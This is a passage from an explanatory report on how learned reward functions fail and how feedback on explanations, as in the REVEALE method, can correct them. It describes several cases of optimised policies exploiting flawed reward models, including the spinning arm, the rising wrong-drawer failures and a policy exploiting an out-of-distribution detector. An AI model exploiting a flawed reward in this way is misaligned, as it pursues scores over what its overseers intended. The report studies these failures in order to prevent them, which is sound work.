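| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 and 124.0 | −27.4 and 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 and 10.3 | −47.2 and 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

In each pair, the first number is for the policy trained on the learned reward. That policy always has the higher learned reward and the lower true reward, so the search succeeded in finding behaviour that the reward model rated highly. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast.

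More data helped more in some tasks than in others. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0 to about 1% in scratching. The exception was a simulated running robot, whose learned reward favoured the wrong policy with 780 comparisons but clearly favoured the policy trained on the true reward with 52,326. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

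### Irrelevant features, noisy labels and missing information

The spinning arm shows that a weak correlation in the training data can mislead an optimiser. The true reward in that task depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the angles and speeds of the joints. Fast movement coincided slightly more often with high reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight, and the policy then spun the arm far faster than in any training trajectory. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved performance drastically, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it got. Removing inputs did not help the feeding robot, because the true reward depends on the feature that misled it, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

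Tien and colleagues then simulated raters who make mistakes. Some chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, some gave less weight to early moments, some skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and some gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies became much worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another that had learned from fewer comparisons and reached 98.5%.

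To see why, the researchers used EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. In the feeding task, they compared each learned reward with the true one, first on the training states and then on the states that policies visited during optimisation:

| Source of the learned reward | Distance on training states | Distance on states visited in optimisation |
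|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels from a Bradley-Terry rater | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward function learned from the noisy labels looked better on the training states but was worse on the states the agent visited. Enlarging the neural network had a similar effect in another comparison, lowering the distance on training states from 0.233 to 0.210 but raising it on visited states from 0.598 to 0.707.

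Missing information reduced performance the most. When the reward model for the feeding task could not observe the food, it learned to reward bringing the spoon near the mouth, and the robot spilled the food on the way. The robot succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe everything that affected the labels. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot failed because the reward model had not learned the goal.

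### Confusion in a fixed set of comparisons

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks with deliberate spurious correlations. "Offline" means all the trajectories come from a fixed dataset. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful trajectories end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but stopping anywhere calms the water. In the other three tasks, the goal's position or colour is usually the same in training but varies in the test.

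Their remedy, IMPEC, spends part of the budget for comparisons on placing selected trajectories in a single ranking:

1. A neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, which measures how uncertain its rewards are.
2. The program picks the trajectory whose place in the ranking would reduce that uncertainty the most.
3. A rater compares it with trajectories already in the ranking until its place is clear.
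4. The program adds every comparison that follows from the ranking. If A beats B and B beats C, it records that A beats C without asking.

With 300 comparisons in a task that also contained lava, IMPEC led to an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. It had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but the evidence is weak because each average comes from five runs. In a larger set of 25 runs per method, ordinary preference learning failed six times and IMPEC twice, a difference that chance could produce about 8% of the time (p = 0.082).

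Chen and colleagues also gave the ordinary method more data. It still sometimes failed with 900 comparisons, and its results became as consistent as IMPEC's only at 1,500. More data probably helped here because some recordings came from an almost random policy, which might stop away from the goal. The two-weight car example had no such exceptions.

### Rewards that cover only the demonstrations

A reward function learned from demonstrations can also fail by giving no guidance in new places. Maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method, fits the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, using the same exponential form as the Bradley-Terry model. This pushes the reward up along the demonstrated paths and down elsewhere. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrated the effect with a task in which a point had to move to the centre of a plane. AIRL, which Fu and colleagues had tested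 in changing mazes, was given four demonstrations that formed an X. It learned high rewards along the X and uniformly low ones everywhere else.

BC-IRL evaluates a reward function by the policy it produces. After the policy takes a training step using the current reward, BC-IRL measures how far the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's and adjusts the reward so that the next step will bring them closer. Since the policy explores during training, the reward has to guide it even in places the demonstrator never visited. In the point task, the learned reward looked like a bowl centred on the goal.

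Szot and colleagues then tested BC-IRL and AIRL on a simulated robot arm, using 100 demonstrations of reaching for targets inside a cube 20 centimetres wide. Policies trained on either reward nearly always reached targets in that cube. When the cube was widened to 55 centimetres and new policies were trained there, those using the BC-IRL reward succeeded in 76% of attempts and those using the AIRL reward in 34%. Old policies reused without new training succeeded in 35% to 48% of attempts, depending on the method.

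This fault was milder than the spinning arm's. In the point task, AIRL's reward was still highest close to the goal, and the new policy reached the goal with three times as much training. A reward function that is flat outside the data slows training, but one with a false peak leads to worse results as the search improves.

### A wrong behaviour that grows along with success

The newest of these tests, published by Luo and colleagues in October 2026, shows that optimisation can also multiply an error that was present from the start. A simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. A reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from eight video frames and the written instruction. Before any training on these scores, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed by opening the upper drawer instead. The researchers then trained the robot's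 policy on different rewards, and compared the changes in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own signal that the task is complete | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate alone would have shown steady progress with any of them. The effect carried over to a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

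Robometer also passed the usual accuracy check. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer one, the figure was 54%, close to chance. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer failures made up only 17% of all failures, and Robometer easily recognised most of the others, in which the robot achieved little.

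Luo and colleagues explain the growth with a formula for a policy that maximises reward while paying a penalty, λ times the KL divergence, for moving away from its starting point. The best such policy changes the probability of each attempt as follows, and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received the average score of its kind and λ were 0.5, the formula would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%. The value of λ is only illustrative, but both rates would rise at any value that keeps the optimisation mild. Under mild optimisation, an outcome becomes more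 common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace, even if it scores below success.

Under strong optimisation, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. In a version of the experiment where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed movement patterns, one training method settled on the patterns with the highest scores. Wrong-drawer failures became dominant in both runs, and success fell.

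Giving a bad output a middling reward can also slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a bad output that is initially more probable than the best one and has a learned reward above the policy's current average but below that of the best output. Training can then move the policy towards the bad output and stall there, even though the reward model ranks the best output highest.

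Engineers can use the rule to check a reward model before training. They let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and flag the reward model if the wrong outcome scores higher on average than the competing attempts. In a second task, stacking cubes, Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. The rate of stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and fell to zero in the other two. The rule was right in all nine of their studies, though in two they applied it only after training.

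They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the video again and scores that version, so opening the upper drawer earns nothing. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The check and the fix both address a failure that the researchers already knew to look for, and neither would reveal an error that nobody had thought to label.

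### When further feedback corrects the error

All these reward functions except those learned by IRL stayed fixed during optimisation. One could reply that an agent that keeps receiving feedback will correct its errors. If the car takes the farm track, a person marks the trip as bad, the reward model lowers its value for the track, and the next policy chooses the main road. The optimiser then helps by finding situations where the reward model overestimates the reward and bringing them to a person's attention. The Atari results of Ibarz and colleagues support this reply, since agents did much worse with a frozen reward model than with one that annotators kept updating.

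In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues trained a policy, then repeatedly sampled ten of its trajectories, compared these with each other and with the original ones, and used the enlarged dataset to update the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had a very low test error and the policy still performed poorly. Adding a penalty for leaving the training data did not help either. The penalty used a second network, trained beforehand to recognise unfamiliar states, and the policy learned to exploit that network as well.

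Even when feedback leads to a good policy, it may leave the reward function wrong. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy and a reward model together for a simulated running robot, collecting new comparisons as the policy improved. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. They varied how much they trained the first policy between rounds of comparison, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The new policy performed worse when the first had trained for longer, even though the extra training improved the first policy.

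McKinney and colleagues suggest that a policy soon stops making bad attempts if it practises a lot, so the later comparisons nearly all concern good running. The reward model then has little basis for guiding an untrained policy. They inspected the error directly in a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The first policy rarely entered the other room, and some reward models gave states there falsely high values. A new policy could seek out those states and earn almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed the failures in this grid, but the researchers caution that this may not work on larger problems.

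Continued feedback corrects the reward mainly along the paths that the current policy takes. That is enough if the policy stays in the same environment and people keep checking it, but not if someone wants to reuse the reward function for another robot or a new environment.

Feedback also cannot correct an error that keeps the agent away from a state. Suppose the farm track is a safe short cut worth 5, but the reward model gives it −10. The car never takes it, so nobody labels such a trip, and the car keeps losing 4 units of reward per trip. Deliberate exploration would solve this, but it would also send the car down the track when the low value is correct.

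The people giving feedback must be able to notice the mistake, too, and the reward model's inputs must contain the information it needs to learn from their feedback. A rater who only checks whether robots open the middle drawer more often will approve of training on Robometer. No number of labels could have taught the feeding robot's reward model about food that was missing from its inputs.

Learning from mistakes fails most seriously when a mistake is irreversible, because the agent learns that the action was wrong only after the damage. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal limits on regret assume the agent can recover from any mistake, and essentially try every behaviour. They study an agent that aims to avoid catastrophe for as long as it operates. Its overall chance of doing so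 is the product of its chances at each step, so a 99.9% chance per step gives only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

Plaut and colleagues model an agent that may ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. They prove that, in general, any algorithm must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. One algorithm does better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. Over longer periods, its safety approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

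*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on a simple version of this idea, in which the agent acts alone when its current state is close to states it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. Whether it asks therefore depends on how it measures closeness. If a car's sensors give nearly the same readings for a dog alone as for a person with dogs, the car will treat the scene as familiar and act without asking.

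## How does feedback on explanations rule out wrong reward functions?

A person who judges an agent's explanations can supply information that the training data lack. In the two-weight car example, the recordings determine only the sum of the weights for driving on, so a function with −10 for a person and 0 for a dog fits them as well as one with −5 for each. But if the car displays its weights along with the reward, the judge can see that the first function ignores dogs and reject it.

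Mahmud and colleagues built REVEALE, short for "reward verification and re-alignment using explanations", on this idea. The agent explains its reward only in situations already in its data. The tester who judges the explanations must know which features make a state good or bad, but doesn't have to think of every situation missing from the data.

### The algorithm

The input is a dataset D of ranked trajectories and a set of test states, which the tester chooses from the data or a program picks at random. The algorithm, called iterative learning and verification of reward (ILV), then runs as follows:

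1. The agent computes a posterior P(R|D), which gives each reward function R a probability in the light of the rankings, and selects the most probable function. For linear rewards, B-REX does this step.
2. For each test state, the tester asks the agent to "explain the reward at this state". The agent displays the reward and a feature attribution, which scores each feature for its influence on that reward.
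3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. If the tester approves, the agent stores the explanation as if the tester had written it.
4. After a rejection, the tester can supply the exact attribution that the intended reward would produce, which Mahmud and colleagues call an oracle explanation. Otherwise, the agent draws another reward function from the posterior, and the tester ranks the two explanations. If they are too alike to rank, the agent can draw more.
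5. The agent adds all this feedback to a set C, computes a new posterior and selects the most probable function again. The cycle repeats until one function passes every test.

The new posterior is a product of three terms:

P(R|D,C) ∝ P(C|R) · P(D|R) · P(R)

P(R) is the probability of the function before any evidence, and P(D|R) comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. The new term, P(C|R), is zero for any function that conflicts with the feedback and the same positive number for all the others. A function agrees with an oracle explanation only if its own explanation matches it exactly. It agrees with a ranking only if its explanation is closer to the higher-ranked explanation than to the lower-ranked one.

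The explanation-consistent reward set contains the reward functions whose explanations the tester approves at every test state. Mahmud and colleagues call a function a solution if it belongs to both this set and the data-consistent reward set. An optimal solution is the one closest to what the person intended.

*REVEALE*, an earlier workshop paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, did not require the tester to give feedback on a rejected explanation. Its method also kept the best reward function found so far, scored first by how well it fitted the rankings and then by how well its explanations matched the feedback.

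### Three kinds of feature attribution

REVEALE can use any explanation for which someone can define a measure of similarity. Mahmud and colleagues tried three existing methods.

The gradient is the rate at which the reward changes with each feature when the others stay the same. For a linear reward, it is the list of weights. If the weights are −10 for a person and 0 for a dog, the gradient is (−10, 0) in every state.

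Mahmud and colleagues define a saliency map as the absolute value of the gradient, which here is (10, 0). It shows how strongly each feature affects the reward but not in which direction.

LIME samples states near the one being explained, computes the reward of each, and fits a linear regression to the results. The regression coefficients are the explanation. When the reward is linear, the coefficients equal the gradient.

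Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give an example in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*. When a tester queries a scene of a person with dogs, the car might display a reward of −0.1 and attributions of 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for an object. The low attribution for the dogs suggests that the car may not stop for a dog alone. The tester could not learn this from just the reward, because the reward can be correct for the recorded scene.

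### One ranking in the two-weight example

Suppose the car's most probable reward function gives the person a weight of −10 and the dog a weight of 0. The tester rejects this function's gradient explanation. The agent then draws another function, which gives both a weight of −5, and the tester ranks that function's explanation higher.

For linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues measure closeness by cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring their lengths. The arrows (−10, 0) and (−5, −5) are 45 degrees apart. A reward function satisfies the ranking only if its own arrow makes a smaller angle with (−5, −5) than with (−10, 0). The boundary is the line midway between the two arrows. For weights that add up to −10, it falls at −7.07 and −2.93.

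The ranking therefore leaves only functions whose dog weight is below −2.93. This rules out every function that treats a lone dog as harmless, though the agent has still not seen an example of a lone dog. Under the normal distributions used earlier, unlimited recordings of people with dogs left a 24% chance that the dog weight was zero or positive, and a single ranking reduces that chance to zero.

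But the same answer makes another error more likely. Weights of 20 for a person and −30 for a dog also satisfy the ranking, but would reward the car for driving on when only a person is in the road. The chance that the person weight is zero or positive rises from 24% to 39%, because the ranking removed many functions with negative person weights and none with positive ones. A second ranking, with (−5, −5) above (0, −10), would correct this, because both weights would then have to lie between −7.07 and −2.93.

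The limits depend on how the agent measures closeness. If it used straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity, the first ranking would leave only dog weights below −2.5.

### What an exact explanation settles

Mahmud and colleagues prove four propositions about the procedure, assuming that all rankings and feedback are correct and that the tester and the agent use the same measure of similarity.

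According to the first proposition, as β in the Bradley-Terry formula grows without limit, the posterior probability of every function outside the solution set falls to zero. Functions that produce exact ties are an exception, because the formula gives a tie a probability of 1/2 at any β, but they make up a negligible share of a continuous range of weights. At an ordinary β, a function that misranks some trajectories becomes less probable but keeps some probability. The proposition guarantees only that a function selected in the limit passes the tests, not that it is the intended one. In that limit, all the functions in the solution set fit the data and the feedback equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

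The second proposition is that a single oracle gradient explanation removes all the ambiguity in a linear reward. The gradient of a linear reward is the list of its weights, and it is the same everywhere, so knowing it at one point is enough. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion in a general theory of learning from explanations.

Under cosine similarity, the exact match fixes only the direction of the weights. The remaining ambiguity does little harm, because weights of (−5, −5) and (−50, −50) point the same way and lead to the same best policy. A bigger problem is that a tester who can write down every weight correctly could have programmed the reward function directly. Mahmud and colleagues call this form of feedback ideal and expect it to be hard to collect outside simple tasks.

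The algorithm also relies on the tester approving only exact explanations, because the agent treats any approved explanation as an oracle explanation. Suppose the intended weights are (−5, −5) and the tester approves (−6, −4) as close enough. The exact-match rule then gives the intended function a probability of zero. With a linear reward, asking about more states would not reveal the mistake, because the gradient is the same in every state.

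An explanation that is only nearly right can still help a great deal if the learning method treats it as approximate. Pukdee and colleagues analyse linear models whose weights must point within a set angle of a reference direction. They measure how flexible a class of models is by how well it can fit random noise. With 1,000 features and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), their upper bound on this flexibility is about a tenth of the usual one, so keeping the bound at a given level takes about a hundredth as many labelled examples. This helps only if a good model lies within the permitted angle.

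### How much a ranking removes

Ranking two explanations is easier than writing one, and the third proposition estimates how many rankings the agent needs. Let g₁ be the higher-ranked gradient and g₂ the lower-ranked one, both scaled to a length of 1. The weights w must then satisfy

w · (g₁ − g₂) > 0

The boundary is a flat surface through the point where all the weights are zero, so it divides the full range of possible weights in half. If every later ranking also halved what remained, k rankings would leave 1/2^k of the range. Removing x% of it would take

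k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

For 99%, k is 6.64, so seven rankings would be enough.

Mahmud and colleagues take the repeated halving from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), which derived it for ranked trajectories. That proof assumes a finite set of reward functions, with the wrong ones spread evenly over the rankings that could eliminate them. Each ranking then halves the expected number of reward functions that remain.

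The assumption fails for functions that are almost right. A function close to the intended one agrees with it about nearly every pair, so very few rankings can tell them apart. Neither paper calculates the size of this effect, but it is easy to do with two weights. If the angle between a wrong function's arrow and the intended one is φ radians, a randomly placed boundary leaves both on the same side with probability 1 − φ/π. The probability that k random rankings all fail to rule out the wrong function is therefore (1 − φ/π)^k, which averages to 1/(k + 1) over all angles.

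Seven random rankings therefore leave an average of 1/8 (12.5%) of the directions, while the formula predicts 0.8%. Removing 99% takes 99 rankings instead of the seven the formula predicts. The formula is more accurate when there are many weights, because most directions are then nearly at right angles to the intended one, and a random ranking eliminates about half of them.

Real explanation pairs are not random either. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes gradient explanations are random vectors, which may not hold in practice, and Brown and colleagues say that sampling such constraints at random is infeasible. But this can help REVEALE, because the agent draws its alternative explanation from the current posterior. Suppose there are two weights and both explanations come from functions drawn evenly from those still possible. The boundary between the explanations then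 always cuts through the remaining range. The first ranking halves the range, and each later one leaves, on average, 7/12 of what remained before it. After seven rankings, about 2% of the directions remain, which is much closer to the formula's figure.

### What saliency maps leave open

The fourth proposition concerns oracle saliency maps, which give the size of every weight but not its sign. With d features, up to 2^d reward functions produce the same map because each weight could be positive or negative, so five features allow up to 32.

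The training data can sometimes determine the signs missing from a saliency map. If the map is (5, 5), the weights could be (5, 5), (5, −5), (−5, 5) or (−5, −5), but only the last pair adds up to −10, the total needed to fit the recordings. The data can't determine the sign for a feature that never occurs in training, such as lava. A saliency map could show that lava matters a lot, but not whether the robot should seek it or avoid it. A gradient would show which, even in a state without lava, as long as the reward function has an input for lava.

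### Mistaken answers

All four propositions assume that the tester makes no mistakes. When P(C|R) can only be zero or a fixed positive number, one wrong answer gives the intended reward function a probability of zero. Later evidence can't raise it, because the posterior is a product that includes that zero. A tester who makes an error in 5% of rankings has a 30% chance of at least one error in seven rankings, and a 96% chance in 64. Contradictory answers can also rule out every reward function.

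A careful tester can also rule out the intended reward function without making a mistake. Suppose the intended weights are (−8, −2), so that a person matters most but a dog matters too. The tester sees the explanations (−10, 0) and (−5, −5), and sensibly prefers the second because the first ignores dogs. But the intended weights have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the first explanation and 0.86 with the second. The tester's answer leaves only dog weights below −2.93, which excludes the intended weight of −2. If the tester answered strictly by cosine similarity, functions with a dog weight of zero would remain.

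Pukdee and colleagues allow for imperfect explanations. They define a penalty that is zero when a model's explanation meets the constraint at a point, and require only that the average penalty stay below a threshold. If the threshold is too low, it can exclude every accurate model. Raising it keeps more good models but also more bad ones.

### Neural-network rewards

When a neural network represents the reward, searching for functions that satisfy every constraint takes too much computation. Mahmud and colleagues instead train the network to minimise the sum of two losses:

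L = L_D + λ · L_E

L_D is the ranking loss from T-REX. L_E is low when the network's explanations agree with the feedback. The number λ sets the balance between them, and at λ = 0 the method is ordinary T-REX.

For oracle explanations, L_E is the total distance between the network's explanations and the correct ones. For rankings, let D₁ be the distance from the network's explanation to the higher-ranked one, and D₂ the distance to the lower-ranked one. Each ranking then adds

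−log [ exp(−α·D₁) / (exp(−α·D₁) + exp(−α·D₂)) ]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with closeness in place of reward, and α sets how much a difference in distance matters. If α = 1, D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 3, the expression in brackets is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the distances are swapped, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the network towards the preferred explanation. A mistaken ranking pushes the network the wrong way, but other evidence can outweigh the mistake.

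This tolerance also means that each answer may provide only weak evidence. The workshop version of REVEALE used a related formula based directly on similarity. With cosine similarity and λ = 1, ranking (−5, −5) above (−10, 0) multiplies the odds of the first function over the second by only 1.34. It would take 16 such answers to multiply those odds by 100. A higher λ would reduce the number of answers needed, but would also increase the damage from an error.

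Training on explanations also adds computation. In experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, the training calculations for a penalty on gradients were 2.5 times slower than those for the ordinary loss.

### When features interact

The gradient can mislead even a perfect tester when one feature's effect depends on another. The following calculation does not come from Mahmud and colleagues, but it uses two of the rules from their car example. Let p be 1 if a person is in the road and 0 otherwise, and let d do the same for a dog. The intended rule, "stop for people or dogs", gives driving on a reward of −(p + d − pd). The wrong rule, "stop for people with dogs", gives it −pd. Both rewards are −1 in the recorded scene. Their gradients in the four possible scenes, again with the person first, are:

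| Scene | Intended: people or dogs | Wrong: only people with dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Person and dog | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Empty road | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Dog alone | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Person alone | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

In the recorded scene, taking the dog away changes nothing under the intended rule, because the car must still stop for the person. Under the wrong rule, taking away either the dog or the person removes the penalty. The gradient is therefore correct, but it makes the intended rule seem to depend on neither feature and the wrong rule seem to depend on both. A tester who wants the car to stop for dogs would probably choose the wrong rule.

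The choice of test state therefore matters. Any set of recordings is likely to include an empty road, where the gradients show what happens when one feature appears by itself, and the intended rule looks right. A tester who doesn't know this has no obvious reason to ask for an explanation of that state.

If LIME samples the four scenes equally often and weights them equally, its regression coefficients are (−0.5, −0.5) for both rules, so no tester could tell the rules apart by their attributions. If it uses only the recorded scene and the two scenes that differ from it by one feature, it reproduces the misleading gradients in the first row.

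Mahmud and colleagues avoid this problem in DogWalk, their simulated version of the car example, by giving the agent a separate input for a human and a dog together. Both rules are then weighted sums of the inputs. With the combination listed last, the gradient in every state is (−1, −1, 1) for the intended rule and (0, 0, −1) for the wrong one. The tester can now tell the rules apart, but has to understand that the final 1 only prevents double counting and doesn't reward the car for driving at people with dogs.

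This solution requires the designers to know in advance which combinations might matter. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. If the designers leave out a combination that matters, a linear reward cannot represent the intended rule exactly, and using a neural network instead brings back the problem with gradients.

### What a local explanation misses

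An explanation of a nonlinear reward describes the function near one state, and the function may behave differently elsewhere. Consider this reward for driving on:

R = −5p − 5d + 20 · max(0, d − p − 0.5)

The last term is a standard building block of neural networks that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. With both a person and a dog in the road, its input is −0.5, so it has no effect. The reward is −10 and the gradient is (−5, −5), as the tester would want. The term also has no effect when the road is empty or has only a person in it. With only a dog in the road, it adds 10, so driving on earns a reward of 5. This function fits the recordings and passes every test that REVEALE could run on states from the data, although nothing about training particularly favors such a term.

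Pukdee and colleagues find a similar limit in their theory. If the constraint at one point is unrelated to the constraints at other points, a model that meets it at a sample of points may still violate it elsewhere. They prove a result for networks with a single hidden layer of threshold units like the one above, but it requires the network's gradient to be close to a reference gradient almost everywhere. Each unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others, so a check where it is inactive cannot limit what it does where it is active.

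They also prove that if the constraints at different points follow a common rule that isn't too complex, a model that meets enough of them will probably meet most of the others. This result applies to new points from the same distribution as the tested ones. A dog alone is a problem because it falls outside that distribution.

It can be hard to make a model follow an explanation at new points, even when they come from the same distribution. In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks using the exact gradients at 20 points. Networks trained with an added penalty for wrong gradients, similar to REVEALE's L_E, matched the true gradients at new points less closely than networks trained with their own method. That method alternates between finding a model that satisfies the constraints while staying close to the current one on 1,000 unlabelled points, and training the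 next model on the labelled data and the first model's predictions for the unlabelled points.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, some widely used attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including at identifying spurious features. The theorems apply to methods that are "complete" and "linear", such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and plain gradients and saliency maps generally don't meet this condition. The results therefore don't directly refute REVEALE, but they undermine any general assumption that an attribution shows what a model will do on other inputs.

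Bilodeau and colleagues find that once someone has defined exactly what they want to know about a model, evaluating it repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. For the car, an engineer could compute the learned reward for a dog alone. Two yes-or-no features give only four scenes to check, and five give 32. With camera images, there are too many possible scenes to check them all, so the engineer would first have to think of testing a dog alone.

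## How well has explanation feedback worked, and can people give it?

Feedback on explanations has worked well in small simulations where the tester apparently makes no mistakes. Mahmud and colleagues tried REVEALE on five simulated tasks. In all five, ranking pairs of gradient explanations led to better behaviour than learning from ranked trajectories alone. There is less evidence that people could give this feedback. In human studies, participants understood the reward function better when they were shown it directly, but they found it harder to understand and reported a higher mental workload as it included more features.

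### Five tasks with a gap in each

The training data for each task had a gap that could produce a data-consistent but wrong reward function:

| Task | What the agent should do | Gap in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Cross a grid without stepping into water | Water is always in the same cells |
| DogWalk | Stop the car for people and for dogs | Dogs never appear without a person |
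| LavaLand | Reach a goal across several types of terrain | There is no lava |
| AVNav | Choose safe and comfortable roads | Roads with good mobile reception tend to have many accidents |
| CoinRush | Collect coins and avoid enemies | Coins and enemies always have the same colours |

The first three tasks have linear rewards. The last two have nonlinear rewards, which the agent learned with a four-layer neural network.

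Mahmud and colleagues generated the training trajectories by solving each task imperfectly. They tested the learned rewards on new versions of the task, with different starting states and dangers in different places. They repeated the experiment with 60 random seeds, each producing a new dataset. The baselines were B-REX for the linear rewards and T-REX for the nonlinear ones, both without explanation feedback. A policy computed from the true reward showed the best possible result.

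The main measures in the experiments were how accurately a learned reward ranked 2,000 pairs of trajectories from the test versions, whether it placed novel states too high or too low compared with the true reward, and how much true reward the resulting policy earned.

### More trajectories, then more explanations

Mahmud and colleagues first varied the size of the dataset from 2 to 2,048 trajectories. B-REX stopped improving at 128 and T-REX at 1,024, because further data from the same source contained nothing about the new situations. Both methods ranked their own training trajectories almost perfectly but did worse on the test versions.

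The researchers then kept those dataset sizes and varied the number of ranked explanation pairs from 2 to 512. Accuracy reached its maximum at 64 pairs for linear rewards and 256 for nonlinear ones. With that much feedback, ranked gradients gave the highest test accuracy in every task except CoinRush and matched the accuracy from exact explanations. The rewards for novel states also became more proportionate to the true ones.

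These results show that explanation feedback adds information that more recordings of the same kind do not. But the baselines received no other kind of extra feedback, so explanations may not be the best use of a tester's time. Someone who can judge 64 explanations might instead compare a few trips with a dog alone, if a simulator can produce them.

### Average and worst-case reward

The table gives the average true reward over the test versions, with the worst case in brackets. The three middle columns use ranked explanations.

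| Task | No explanation feedback | Gradients | Saliency maps | LIME | True reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 (−7.1) | 2.00 (2.0) | 2.00 (2.0) | 2.00 (2.0) | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 (−6.8) | −2.01 (−2.1) | −15.6 (−23.0) | −2.01 (−2.1) | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 (−7.8) | −2.50 (−2.5) | −5.50 (−5.5) | −2.50 (−2.5) | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 (−24.0) | −4.41 (−4.7) | −4.51 (−4.8) | −5.07 (−5.5) | −3.58 |
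| CoinRush | 0.00 (0.0) | 29.11 (17.7) | 28.57 (17.0) | 29.34 (29.3) | 29.34 |

Gradients and LIME have identical results on the first three tasks because they produce the same explanation when the reward is linear. Both came within 0.01 of the best possible average on those tasks.

AVNav was harder. Ranked gradients closed about 68% of the gap between T-REX and the true reward, and exact gradients closed about 81%, with an average of −4.08. The worst case improved most, from −24.0 to −4.7. In CoinRush, ranked gradients averaged close to the optimum, but their worst case was only 17.7.

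In AVNav, LIME did worse than gradients when the tester ranked explanations, but nearly as well when the tester supplied exact explanations. Mahmud and colleagues point out that LIME's explanation of one state depends on the rewards of many nearby states, so an error in the feedback can spread to all of them.

They also counted how often each policy avoided water, lava, people and dogs in the three linear tasks. Policies trained with ranked gradients or LIME avoided the danger in WaterWorld and LavaLand but ran into it 11% of the time in DogWalk. Some of these encounters may have been unavoidable, since the average reward was almost optimal. Policies trained without explanation feedback failed in all three tasks.

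### When saliency maps made the car worse

In DogWalk, feedback on saliency maps led to an average reward of −15.6, far below the −4.19 that B-REX achieved without it. According to Mahmud and colleagues, the maps could show that dogs mattered but not whether a dog should raise or lower the reward.

The weights from the previous section suggest how this could do more harm than having no explanation at all. The intended reward for driving on has a weight of −1 for a person, −1 for a dog and +1 for the combination. Its saliency map is (1, 1, 1), and three choices of signs reproduce the recorded reward of −1 for driving on past a person with dogs:

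| Weights for person, dog and both together | Reward for driving on at a dog alone | Reward for driving on at a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 (intended) | −1 | −1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | −1 | +1 |

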